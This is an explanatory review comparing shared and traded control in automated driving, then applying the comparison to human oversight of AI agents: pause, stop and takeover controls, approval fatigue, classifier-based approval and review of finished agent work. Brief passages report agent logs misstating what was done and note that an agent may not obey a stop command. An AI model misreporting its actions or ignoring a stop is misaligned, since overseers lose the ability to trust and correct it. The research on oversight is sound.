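In most takeover experiments, the driver has to take over all the steering within seconds. Sharing the steering throughout would avoid this sudden change, but it would also give up some of the benefits of automation. De Winter and colleagues debated the two approaches for about ten years before publishing their arguments in 2022. Abbink argues for sharing control, de Winter argues for trading it between driver and automation, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. They consider only cars and haptic shared control, and both sides assume the same automation, so they disagree only about how to connect it to the driver.

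### The case for sharing

Abbink thinks automation that works always and everywhere is a long way off, and until then most manufacturers leave the driver responsible for catching its errors. He attributes supervising drivers' poor awareness, fading skills and excessive trust to the decision to hand control back and forth between driver and automation, not to automation itself.

When a driver and the automation share control, the driver steers continuously. If the automation turns the wheel the wrong way, the driver feels the error and corrects it immediately. The automation stays on, so the driver doesn't have to cross a threshold to override it or reactivate it afterwards. Abbink accepts that trading control between human and automation works in airliners, but points out that airlines select and train their pilots, who work in pairs and usually have more time than drivers. He would also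 accept it in cars once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does while it is active.

Drivers can feel only some of what the automation intends. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* that forces on a wheel convey the steering action of that moment, but not what the automation plans for a few seconds later. If a van is parked 80 metres ahead, a system that has detected it feels the same as one that has missed it until the first starts to steer. De Winter adds that the forces can be too weak to notice when the driver follows the automation's path closely or holds the wheel loosely, so the driver may not know whether the guidance is on.

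### The case for trading

De Winter's main objection to shared control is that the driver's mistakes can still affect the steering. He considers the gains over manual steering small, and says researchers found them in tasks such as lane keeping, which machines already do better alone.

De Winter also expects shared control to annoy drivers, for example when the automation starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Software that predicts the driver's intention would reduce such conflicts, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong. He cites a study of production cars in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the steering forces were uncomfortable. Shared control does not necessarily reduce workload either. In another study, workload was higher with Volvo's Pilot Assist than in manual driving, which de Winter attributes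 partly to the status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings that the system needs.

De Winter's best evidence comes from a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and others, in which automation steered around a pedestrian in an emergency. Under traded control, the automation disconnected the steering wheel so the driver could not interfere. Under shared control, the swerve still needed the driver's help, and some drivers crashed even when the automation was steering correctly. The researchers also programmed the automation to steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes this happens in 1% of emergencies and the automation works in the rest. He then expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with automation alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

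The result depends on how often the automation is wrong. Let *p* be the share of emergencies in which it steers wrongly. Let *a* be the collision rate under shared control when the automation is right, and *b* the rate when it is wrong. Automation alone crashes whenever it is wrong, so it causes fewer collisions than sharing if

*p* < (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

If drivers with strong guidance corrected every error, *b* would be zero and De Winter's figure of 55 would make *a* about 5.6%. Automation alone would still do better unless it steered wrongly in more than about 5% of emergencies. De Winter claims that it would do better even at 25%. With strong guidance, that can only be true if drivers seldom managed to steer against the motor when it was wrong, which is an argument against stiff guidance as well as for trading. The calculation also leaves out the collisions that automation would cause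 in false alarms, by disconnecting the wheel and swerving when there is no danger.

Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems from the debate because they act only when a driver has almost no time left and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of leaving out the counterexample. But a car could share the steering in normal traffic and still take over in the last second before a crash, if the driver lets it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found in *Who's the Boss?* that participants were often unwilling to let go of the wheel and give the automation authority.

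### Keeping to the lane

"Better" can mean following the intended path more closely, recovering when the automation is wrong, or feeling more in control. A system can improve any one of these without improving the others.

Shared control improves path-following compared with manual steering. In one simulator study that de Winter cites, drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. In another, on a wider road, it fell from 23 to between 14 and 16 centimetres. He also cites a car-following study in which drivers with a force-feedback accelerator pedal kept a slightly less steady gap than drivers without one.

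These studies compare shared control with manual driving, so they provide little evidence about how it compares with handing control over. Abbink cites an experiment by Mulder, Abbink and Boer in which driver and automation together kept to the lane better than either did alone. But the experimenters had kept the guiding forces small so that drivers could override them, and the automation had to steer with the same weak motor when it drove alone. Automation designed to drive by itself would have been harder to beat. In a test with a real car on a road with magnetic markers, such a controller steered more accurately than a human driver.

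If lane-keeping were the goal, trading control would therefore be better wherever the automation works. Abbink calls the gains from shared control in routine driving a secondary benefit and does not base his case on lane-keeping.

### Recovering from the automation's errors

Supporters of shared control most often cite a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, which simulated a sensor failure just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone using traded control left the road. De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible place is rare. Its rarity affects how much weight the result deserves in an overall count of crashes, but it does not explain why only the drivers with shared control recovered.

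In 2022 Petermeijer and colleagues compared shared control with handing control over (traded control) on a test track, using the same control software for both. The automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control steered further out against resistance from the motor. Both responses have a drawback, but the drivers preferred shared control.

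In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied recovery by making the automation fail in every automated run. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, recruited from Delft University of Technology, wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated car along a two-lane rural road. The car kept itself at 50 km/h, and participants had no working pedals. They had to move into the path of oncoming traffic to pass nine slower vehicles.

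Each participant drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four times with shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. Once in every automated run, the automation silently followed a path towards the side of a motorcycle, as if it had not detected the motorcycle. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they would have to intervene.

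In the traded mode, the automation lost all its authority as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and began to regain it once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, the threshold corresponds to a force of about 1 newton at the rim, so almost any deliberate movement would switch the automation off. The return rule is harder on the driver, who may need very little torque to hold a steady course alongside another vehicle. The automation could then start steering again in the middle of the manoeuvre.

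The table gives the differences in standard deviations, so that measures in different units are comparable.

| Measure | Shared compared with traded | Size of difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | More | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Strongest steering torque | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
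| Torque conflict | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Deviation from the automation's path | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | No clear difference | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Steering reversals | No clear difference | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The two largest differences are the least reliable, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two modes. They marked the start of a reaction or intervention when driver and motor pushed in opposite directions under shared control, but when authority switched between the driver and the automation under traded control. Shared control could therefore have produced more interventions only because brief disagreements were counted as interventions.

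Time to collision and strongest torque do not have this problem. Drivers sharing control kept a larger margin from the motorcycle and did not have to steer as hard. This supports Abbink's claim about recovery, though the effect on the margin is modest.

The traded mode was also easy to outperform because it gave no warnings or takeover requests. George and colleagues say that neither mode represents the state of the art. They chose versions that would contrast strongly, and they treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about shared and traded control. Their participants were few, young and mostly from academia, and could not control speed. In every failure, the human knew better than the automation, a situation that ought to favor shared control.

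### Feeling in control

In the Delft experiment, George and colleagues set out to measure how far drivers experience meaningful human control. This ethical standard for automated systems has two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the people it concerns, and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one person. Earlier researchers had derived four more practical properties from these conditions. George and colleagues asked drivers about three: whether driver and car understood each other, whether the driver had enough control, and whether the driver felt responsible. They left out the fourth, a clear definition of where and when the system may operate, because it was the same in both modes.

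After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They gave shared control higher ratings for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. They felt about equally understood in each mode and gave both modes high ratings for responsibility. The researchers had not predicted how the modes would affect these ratings and did not correct for the number of tests, so they present the differences as leads for further research.

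A better-supported result is that the more the driver's and motor's torques opposed each other during a run, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and the data confirmed only this one. But it would still be significant after a strict correction for 15 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.003.

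The car's controller followed a recorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to the driver. Participants felt understood when the path happened to match what they wanted and the wheel resisted them little. This can help designers reduce annoyance, but it also means that a well-tuned motor can give drivers the impression of mutual understanding when the car does not understand them.

The feeling of control is also an unreliable measure of actual control. Drivers were more likely to rate their control as sufficient in runs where they had reacted later to the failure, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. This result would not remain significant under the strict statistical correction and may be due to chance. A study that relied on ratings alone could still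 have favored the design in which people intervened too late.

### Sharing control during a takeover

A compromise is to give either the driver or the automation full control for most of the journey and have them share it for a few seconds at the handover. The automation would then guide drivers' steering until they regain stable control. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019) cites studies in which drivers needed 6 to 9 seconds to keep a steady position in the lane, and up to 40 seconds for their steering to settle completely.

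In Van Dintel's master's project at Delft, 30 drivers played Angry Birds on a screen beside the wheel while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. A stationary vehicle then appeared in their lane, and a beep and a flashing icon told them to take over, with either 5 or 7 seconds left. Each driver did this ten times with traded control and ten times with shared control. In the traded version, the automation released the wheel when the driver applied more than 2 newton-metres of torque or braked. In the shared version, the same actions weakened the automation, but it kept guiding the driver through the lane change. The 2 newton-metre threshold is ten times the one in George and colleagues' experiment, so "traded control" covers systems that feel very different.

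In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* (Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2020), guided drivers steered more consistently and had lower sideways acceleration. They were on a path clear of the stationary vehicle sooner but passed closer to it, which the paper describes as a larger margin lengthwise and a smaller one sideways.

The likely reason is that the software planned every lane change to last 4 seconds. With a 5-second warning, drivers took about 2 seconds to react, which left only 3 seconds for the manoeuvre. Drivers wanted to turn more sharply and had to push against the guidance, and torque conflicts were higher with the shorter warning. A planner that adjusted to the remaining time might remove much of this problem. It would have to estimate the urgency correctly, since guidance planned for a gentle lane change resists the driver most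 in an emergency.

Four drivers collided with the obstacle under traded control and one under shared control, which is weak evidence that shared control is safer. Five collisions in 600 takeovers are too few for a comparison, and they happened because drivers reacted too late, when the two methods were identical until the driver reacted. A logging error had also shortened the warning from 7 to 5 seconds in 45 of the traded takeovers, so traded control had more urgent cases. Van Dintel moved those takeovers into the 5-second group and replaced the collisions with each driver's average from other runs, which removed the worst outcomes from the steering measures. Drivers rated the two methods as equally satisfying, and the difference in their usefulness ratings was not statistically significant.

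*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested guided takeovers in a real car with 26 people. The system first guided the driver's steering and then, as the driver recovered, made only small corrections. Steering became stable after an average of 4.4 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds when the automation faded out. Part of that gain may have come from the motor helping to hold the wheel, rather than from the driver. The car was also travelling at only 36 km/h, and the tests included no emergencies.

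Who starts the handover may matter as much as how it happens. In *Safe and seamless transfer of control authority*, Maggi (2022) studied non-urgent handovers in two simulator experiments. Steering assistance helped when the system handed over control, but Maggi advises against it when the driver takes over, because it leads to conflicts. A driver who takes over unprompted has usually already decided where to steer, and may be taking over because the automation is wrong.

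### Driving faster, and driving without the guidance

If guidance makes driving easier, drivers may respond by going faster, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, tested this on a narrow, winding lane where drivers chose their speed. Drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. A car at the higher speed has about 15% more energy in a crash, while guidance brought cars an average of only 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane.

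In the same study, gradually reducing the guiding torque above a certain speed stopped drivers from going faster than they did without guidance. De Winter would rather use a system that prevents speeding altogether, while Abbink regards the problem as real but solvable by design. Trading control does not avoid this problem, since drivers in an earlier simulator study also drove faster with adaptive cruise control.

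Another objection to shared control is that drivers may come to depend on the guidance, as some pilots did with force cues near a flight limit. De Winter also cites the guidance hypothesis from motor learning research. He suggests that sharing control could even be worse for drivers' skill than trading it, because they would switch between cars whose steering feels different.

The effects found in driving have been milder so far. In a simulator comparison with 32 drivers, continuous guidance left short-lived after-effects, while guidance that acted only outside a half-metre band around the lane centre left none. But drivers performed better with continuous guidance and were more satisfied with it. A designer who expects the system to switch off often might still accept the weaker support to avoid after-effects.

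Traded control also withdraws help, but all at once. Abbink thinks continuous steering protects skill, and de Winter suggests it may erode it, but neither prediction has been tested.

### How complex the road is

Petermeijer accuses both colleagues of choosing convenient evidence. In his view, Abbink ignores the nuisance that imperfect automation causes under shared control too, and has little proof that holding the wheel keeps a driver attentive. De Winter blames nearly all crashes on human error, but Petermeijer argues that most crashes are bound to be classed that way because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car.

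Petermeijer traces their disagreement to different assumptions about the environment. De Winter assumes roads that automation can handle, or soon will, while Abbink assumes roads where it regularly encounters situations it cannot handle. In a simple environment, the car can predict when it will reach its limits and warn the driver well in advance, so trading control works well. For example, the motorway system that Mercedes-Benz announced in 2021 operated only up to 60 km/h and gave drivers 10 seconds' notice. Where the limits are unclear and warnings would come late or not at all, a driver who is already steering under shared control can correct an error as it happens. In the most complex traffic, such as a crowded city centre, Petermeijer expects even shared control to fail often enough that the driver should steer alone.

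All three agree on this, but they present it as a hypothesis. They drew their curves of performance against complexity without data, and they do not say how to measure complexity. What counts as complex also depends on the automation, so better sensors and software would make trading control the better choice on more roads, though drivers may be less prepared for the errors that remain.

If the arrangement depends on the environment, it also has to change during a journey. A car might take over the steering on the motorway, share it with the driver on the road into town and leave it to the driver in the centre. The driver would have to know which arrangement applied at each moment, and could safely let go of the wheel only on the motorway.

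## Interrupting, redirecting and taking over from AI agents

People mostly trade control with AI agents instead of sharing it. The user sets a task, then watches, does other work or steps in. The user has to make any correction with clicks and typed instructions.

A user might ask an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for at most €600, flying out on Friday and back on Sunday. The agent plans to find a flight, fill in the passenger's details, pay, save the confirmation and then book a hotel for two nights. The user may want to intervene at any step, and the interface determines what intervening can still achieve.

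### Seeing and shaping the work

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems for recurring interface elements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI in detail. The system's agent can use a browser, run code and handle files.

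An activity view shows what the agent has done and is doing. Magentic-UI lists the planned steps and each action in one panel and shows the live browser in another. Clicking the icon beside an action opens a screenshot from that moment. The written account can be wrong. In one test session, the log listed three items added to a pizza order when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions. A user booking a flight is therefore safer checking the date on the airline's page as well as in the agent's summary.

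An editable plan lets the user redirect the agent before it starts. Changing "Sunday" to "Monday" costs nothing if the agent hasn't bought anything yet. But a plan cannot list every choice, because the agent discovers some along the way, such as whether to take a cheap fare that excludes luggage. Magentic-UI can also revise its plan when it meets an obstacle, and several people who tried it wanted the changes shown more clearly.

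An approval prompt makes the agent wait for permission. Magentic-UI asks before taking actions it cannot reverse. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which asked before placing an order or sending an email. Some systems also let users write their own rules for when the agent must ask. For a flight booking, a useful prompt would give the dates, total price and refund terms, since a bare "Continue?" leaves the user to find them. Some Magentic-UI users wanted to be able to propose an alternative as well as accept or reject.

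### Pausing, stopping and handing back

A pause suspends the agent and keeps its plan and its record of the task, while a stop ends the run. Feng and colleagues group both under interruption. They point out that the designer must also decide whether the system aborts an action already in progress or lets it finish. An agent may not obey a stop command even if the interface offers one.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need something milder than an emergency stop. Restarting after a stop can be slow and costly, so people avoid the button and let a doubtful process run. Herrmann proposes what he calls an intervention, which changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case. The automation stays ready in the background and signals when it resumes.

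Herrmann's example is a truck's emergency braking assistant, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it for a set time would avoid that. The argument makes sense for agents too, but it is conceptual. Herrmann reports no user study, found no complete intervention interface to test, and takes his examples from vehicles, warehouses and smart homes.

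An automatic restart also suits a braking assistant better than an AI travel agent, because a truck is usually safer with the assistant on. A travel agent that resumes by itself after five minutes may buy something while the user is still reading the fare rules. For an agent that can spend money, the safer default is to stay paused until the user presses a button.

In a takeover, the user operates the browser or workspace directly. Magentic-UI allows this at any point, and the agent waits while the user chooses a seat or solves a login problem without having to describe every click. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in Operator and the later ChatGPT agent, in which the user had to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email or banking. The agent stopped taking its regular screenshots on these sites, which protects private information but leaves less evidence for the agent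 or the user to consult afterwards.

A system can undo an agent's change to a file in a code base if it has kept the earlier version, but it cannot undo many effects on the web, such as emails and payments. Some Magentic-UI users wanted to go back to the step where an error occurred, correct it and continue. Software can restore the agent's plan to that step, but doing so does not reverse changes to outside records, such as an airline's.

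The intervention ends when the user returns control. Herrmann wants the interface to make clear who is in control before, during and after the intervention, including to other people the change affects. With an agent, the user also has to pass on what they did in the meantime, because a "Resume" button alone lets the agent continue but doesn't indicate that the situation has changed.

### After the payment and before the confirmation

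Suppose the user has approved a €240 flight that the agent found, and the agent has submitted the payment. Two seconds later, before the confirmation page has loaded, the user remembers that they want to stay until Monday and interrupts. The airline may have received nothing, may be processing the payment or may already have issued the ticket, and neither the user nor the agent knows which.

| Control | Before payment | Payment sent, no confirmation | After confirmation |
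|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the payment back | Holds back the hotel booking, but not the payment | Holds back the hotel booking and leaves the ticket valid |
| Stop | Ends the task with nothing bought | Ends the agent's work, though the airline may still issue the ticket | Ends the agent's work and leaves the ticket valid |
| Undo | Clears the form or restores an earlier step | Cannot recall the payment, and may have no booking to cancel yet | Depends on the airline's cancellation and refund terms |

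A pause is the best choice here if the system offers one. It prevents the agent from booking the wrong hotel nights and keeps the details the user needs to trace the payment. A stop would do the same only if it preserved the log. In either case, showing "Cancelled" would be misleading. A better message would be "Agent paused. Payment of €240 sent, result unknown. No hotel booked."

Trying again at this point could charge the user twice. A payment service can guard against duplicates by giving each request a unique identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one, but an agent that reloads the page and fills in the form again may create a new identifier. Before retrying, the agent or the user should look for the booking in the airline's records, the email inbox or the card account.

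Say the user takes over the browser, finds that the airline has issued the ticket, and moves the return flight to Monday for another €35. The agent's saved plan still has it waiting for a confirmation page, with a Sunday return and a two-night stay. Before it continues, it needs to know:

- that the payment succeeded, with the booking reference, so that it does not pay again
- that the user changed the return to Monday on purpose, so that it does not treat the new date as an error and change it back
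- that the stay is now three nights and the flight has cost €275, which leaves €325 for the hotel
- that any earlier approval of a hotel no longer applies, because the dates and the budget per night have changed.

The budget shows why the agent has to plan again instead of continuing from the next step. Before the change, the agent had €360 for two nights, or €180 a night. It now has about €108 a night, so a hotel the user approved earlier may be too expensive.

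The user may forget to mention some of this, so the agent should reread the booking, compare it with its saved plan and show the user the differences before it acts. A summary such as "Return: Monday. Hotel: three nights, up to €108 a night" lets the user check whether the agent has understood the change, and whether it has replaced the old instruction with the new one or is trying to satisfy both.

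### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

These controls help only if the user notices that something needs correcting. Tang and colleagues tested this with dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a data-sharing box ticked in advance. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight.

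The participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, signal approval by letting it play, or signal disagreement by skipping the rest. The study therefore measured whether people noticed a reason to object, and could not show whether they would have stopped a live agent in time.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped people avoid manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows higher avoidance in only ten. Avoidance was unchanged in four tasks, where everyone had already succeeded alone, and lower in two. Each percentage is based on only about 10 to 12 people, so small differences mean little, but some differences were large. Avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, and of confusingly worded questions from 45% to 82%.

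It is less clear that supervision caused the gain, because the study compared people working alone with people supervising Operator, and part of the gain may come from the agent. In an earlier phase, Operator ran the same tasks without a supervisor. It avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervised teams did worst on those five, with avoidance rates of 25% to 82%, compared with over 90% for each of the 11.

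One of those five patterns made people believe they had to register an account. Only 25% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 40% of people working alone. Some participants considered registration normal, so a prompt asking whether to create an account would not have alerted them. An approval prompt that repeats a website's misleading question passes the manipulation on to the user.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen and missed manipulation elsewhere on the site. In 66% of answers about supervised tasks, people reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one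 of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

### Checking finished work

Many users will return to an agent after it has finished, when they can no longer interrupt it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three Magentic-UI tasks at once. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, which failed in 10 of 12 attempts, was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the failed attempts, the agent didn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

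The next study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. Twelve people judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

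For the last study, the researchers added a checklist to the activity log and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
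| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the reported averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The time saving is uncertain in such a small group, and a statistical interval around it includes zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is also uncertain, but it is more worrying because users have less reason to check a requirement marked with a green tick, and in this study the ticks were based on the agent's own account even when it was wrong.

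### Silent defects in code

Software development allows a stricter test, because researchers can plant a defect and know whether anyone fixed it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each build six short Python functions with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing did not guarantee correct code.

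Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had a result. When they missed one, they were usually sure of their work, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They had rarely been idle, as the number of tasks that reached each stage shows:

| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
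| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two by inspecting and editing the code directly. The largest drop-off was between checking the agent's work at all and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge necessarily revealed this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Some people asked the agent to check its own work, which left the choice of test to the agent.

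*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers use test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. This shortcut is unreliable, since the silent defects had all passed the tests supplied. The study also found that, in addition to monitoring the agent and reviewing the result, developers do much of their oversight early, by setting limits and planning with the agent.

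Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the pattern is tentative but worth further research. It resembles the test-track crashes that followed half an hour of faultless automation.

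Participants with more Python experience fixed more silent defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Frequent use of agents may not teach people to recognise the agents' errors. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task. Given this variation, the short tasks and the artificial defects, the overall rate would not carry over to ordinary software work.

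### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, then needed permission by default for every file change and terminal command. This seems safer than relying on people to catch errors in finished work, but it meant users could not start a large task and walk away. The constant requests also lead to what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

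The developers' own data fit this description. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove inattention, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. A better test is whether people reject a dangerous command.

The software vendor Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

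Anthropic made this automatic mode the default for individual and team users in August 2026 and claims that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. However, the company was evaluating its own product, and it benefits when agents run for longer. Catch rates also need to be weighed against false alarms, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, unless the later commands were harder to judge, it is hard to explain the decline within a session by anything other than fading attention.

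Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. The two rates do not measure attention alone, because plans also give people more to disagree with and a user may reject one just to refine it. Still, they suggest that a person's judgement has more effect when deciding on the whole task than when approving its fiftieth command.

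### Approving each step or monitoring and interrupting

Users seem to move from approving steps towards monitoring as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions, and the site jc-aiwiki summarises its self-reported figures. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as interrupting more often when something seems unusual.

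People who interrupt more often are not necessarily supervising better. Someone who approves every step can object at the next prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off must interrupt to object. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. The data show how people use the controls, but measuring how well the controls work would also require a count of missed errors.

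Step-by-step approval lets the user prevent an action. Monitoring lets them follow the direction of the whole task, but they may notice an error only after the agent has acted. The choice should therefore depend on whether anyone can reverse the action. In the Lisbon task, the agent can compare fares and open pages without asking, because the user can easily redirect it later. The payment needs approval because it is sent before the user can press pause.

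Limiting what an agent can access reduces the need for human intervention. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running the agent's tools, so a wrong command cannot damage anything outside it. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. An AI travel agent could similarly work with a virtual payment card limited to €600. The card would cap the cost of a mistake, such as booking the wrong date, but would not prevent it.

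### Where the comparison with force feedback holds

Information has to flow both ways between a user and an AI agent, as it does between pilots on linked control columns. The user needs to see what the agent is about to do and how it has understood their correction. If the user types a correction into a chat window and the agent doesn't acknowledge it, the user can't tell how it was understood until the agent next acts.

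Users of AI agents, like drivers who share the steering with a motor, also need options between not intervening and stopping the system completely. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. The lowest is interrupting the system until a situation has passed, followed by taking over in detail and then temporarily changing a rule or limit. At the higher levels, the user experiments with such changes, sets them for a future period, or has to consider effects on several processes at once. Herrmann derived this order from theory and did not test it.

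For the Lisbon trip, the lower levels could mean pausing the agent, choosing the flight by hand, or telling it to avoid night flights on this trip only. The interface has to show that this last instruction applies to one trip. Otherwise, a user who thinks they made an exception may find months later that they set a permanent rule.

Like pilots and drivers, the user also needs confirmation that an override took effect. An agent's interface therefore needs to show which actions have finished, which are still in progress and which will no longer happen. A button that changes colour when pressed shows only that the interface registered the click.

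### Where the comparison fails

When a driver and a motor both turn a steering wheel, the wheel can settle at an angle between the two that they would each produce alone. An agent's task has no shared variable like this angle. If the user wants to return on Monday and the agent is booking a return on Sunday, no date in between offers a compromise. A driver can also turn the wheel harder, but a user has no equivalent, because typing an instruction twice gives it no more weight unless the software is designed to treat repetition that way.

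The system therefore needs explicit rules for conflicts. If the user edits the passenger's name while the agent is filling in the same form, the software could lock the form, keep the last change or ask the user, who cannot tell by feel which it will do. Vibration in a mouse or phone could draw attention to a conflict, as the wrist vibration did for pilots who missed mode changes, but the user would still have to read what the conflict was about.

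Speed is another difference. Force feedback works because the wheel, the arm and the car all take time to move, so a driver can resist a turn while it is happening. A click takes effect at once, and after the agent has submitted a form, the user can only deal with the consequences. Designers can add a delay by holding an irreversible action for, say, ten seconds and showing a cancel button. That would have helped the user who remembered Monday two seconds after the payment, but not someone in another room.

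Linked controls are also designed for one person with a hand on one machine. Magentic-UI's users already wanted to leave several tasks running and return later, but they found the long logs hard to review. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running concurrently on one internal platform. If each agent needed one approval per hour and each decision took ten seconds, the approvals would occupy about 83 people full-time.

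When thousands of agents run at once, people can inspect only some of the work, and software has to choose what they see. The controls also have to change, because a supervisor may need to stop one agent, all the agents working on one task, or every agent with access to a certain account. Stopping thousands at once would leave thousands of tasks at different stages, some between payment and confirmation. The interface would then have to sort the unfinished actions by the effects they could still have, because nobody could read all the logs.

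## Overriding AI recommendations, and what the law requires

Many AI systems assess one case at a time rather than steering a vehicle or carrying out a long task. They give a score or recommendation on questions such as whether a scan shows cancer, whether a family qualifies for a benefit, whom to interview, or whether to grant a loan. A person then accepts or overrides the output. This kind of override takes no strength and usually no speed, since a caseworker, for example, can reverse a recommendation with a click. Its value depends on whether the person can tell a wrong output from a right one.

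### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reversing a decision corrects it if it was wrong but introduces an error if it was right.

| | Errors reversed | Correct outputs reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Reviewer B | 50 | 54 | 104 |

Both reviewers catch 50 of the 100 errors. Reviewer A wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct outputs, for a net gain of 5 correct outputs, while Reviewer B wrongly reverses 6%, for a net loss of 4.

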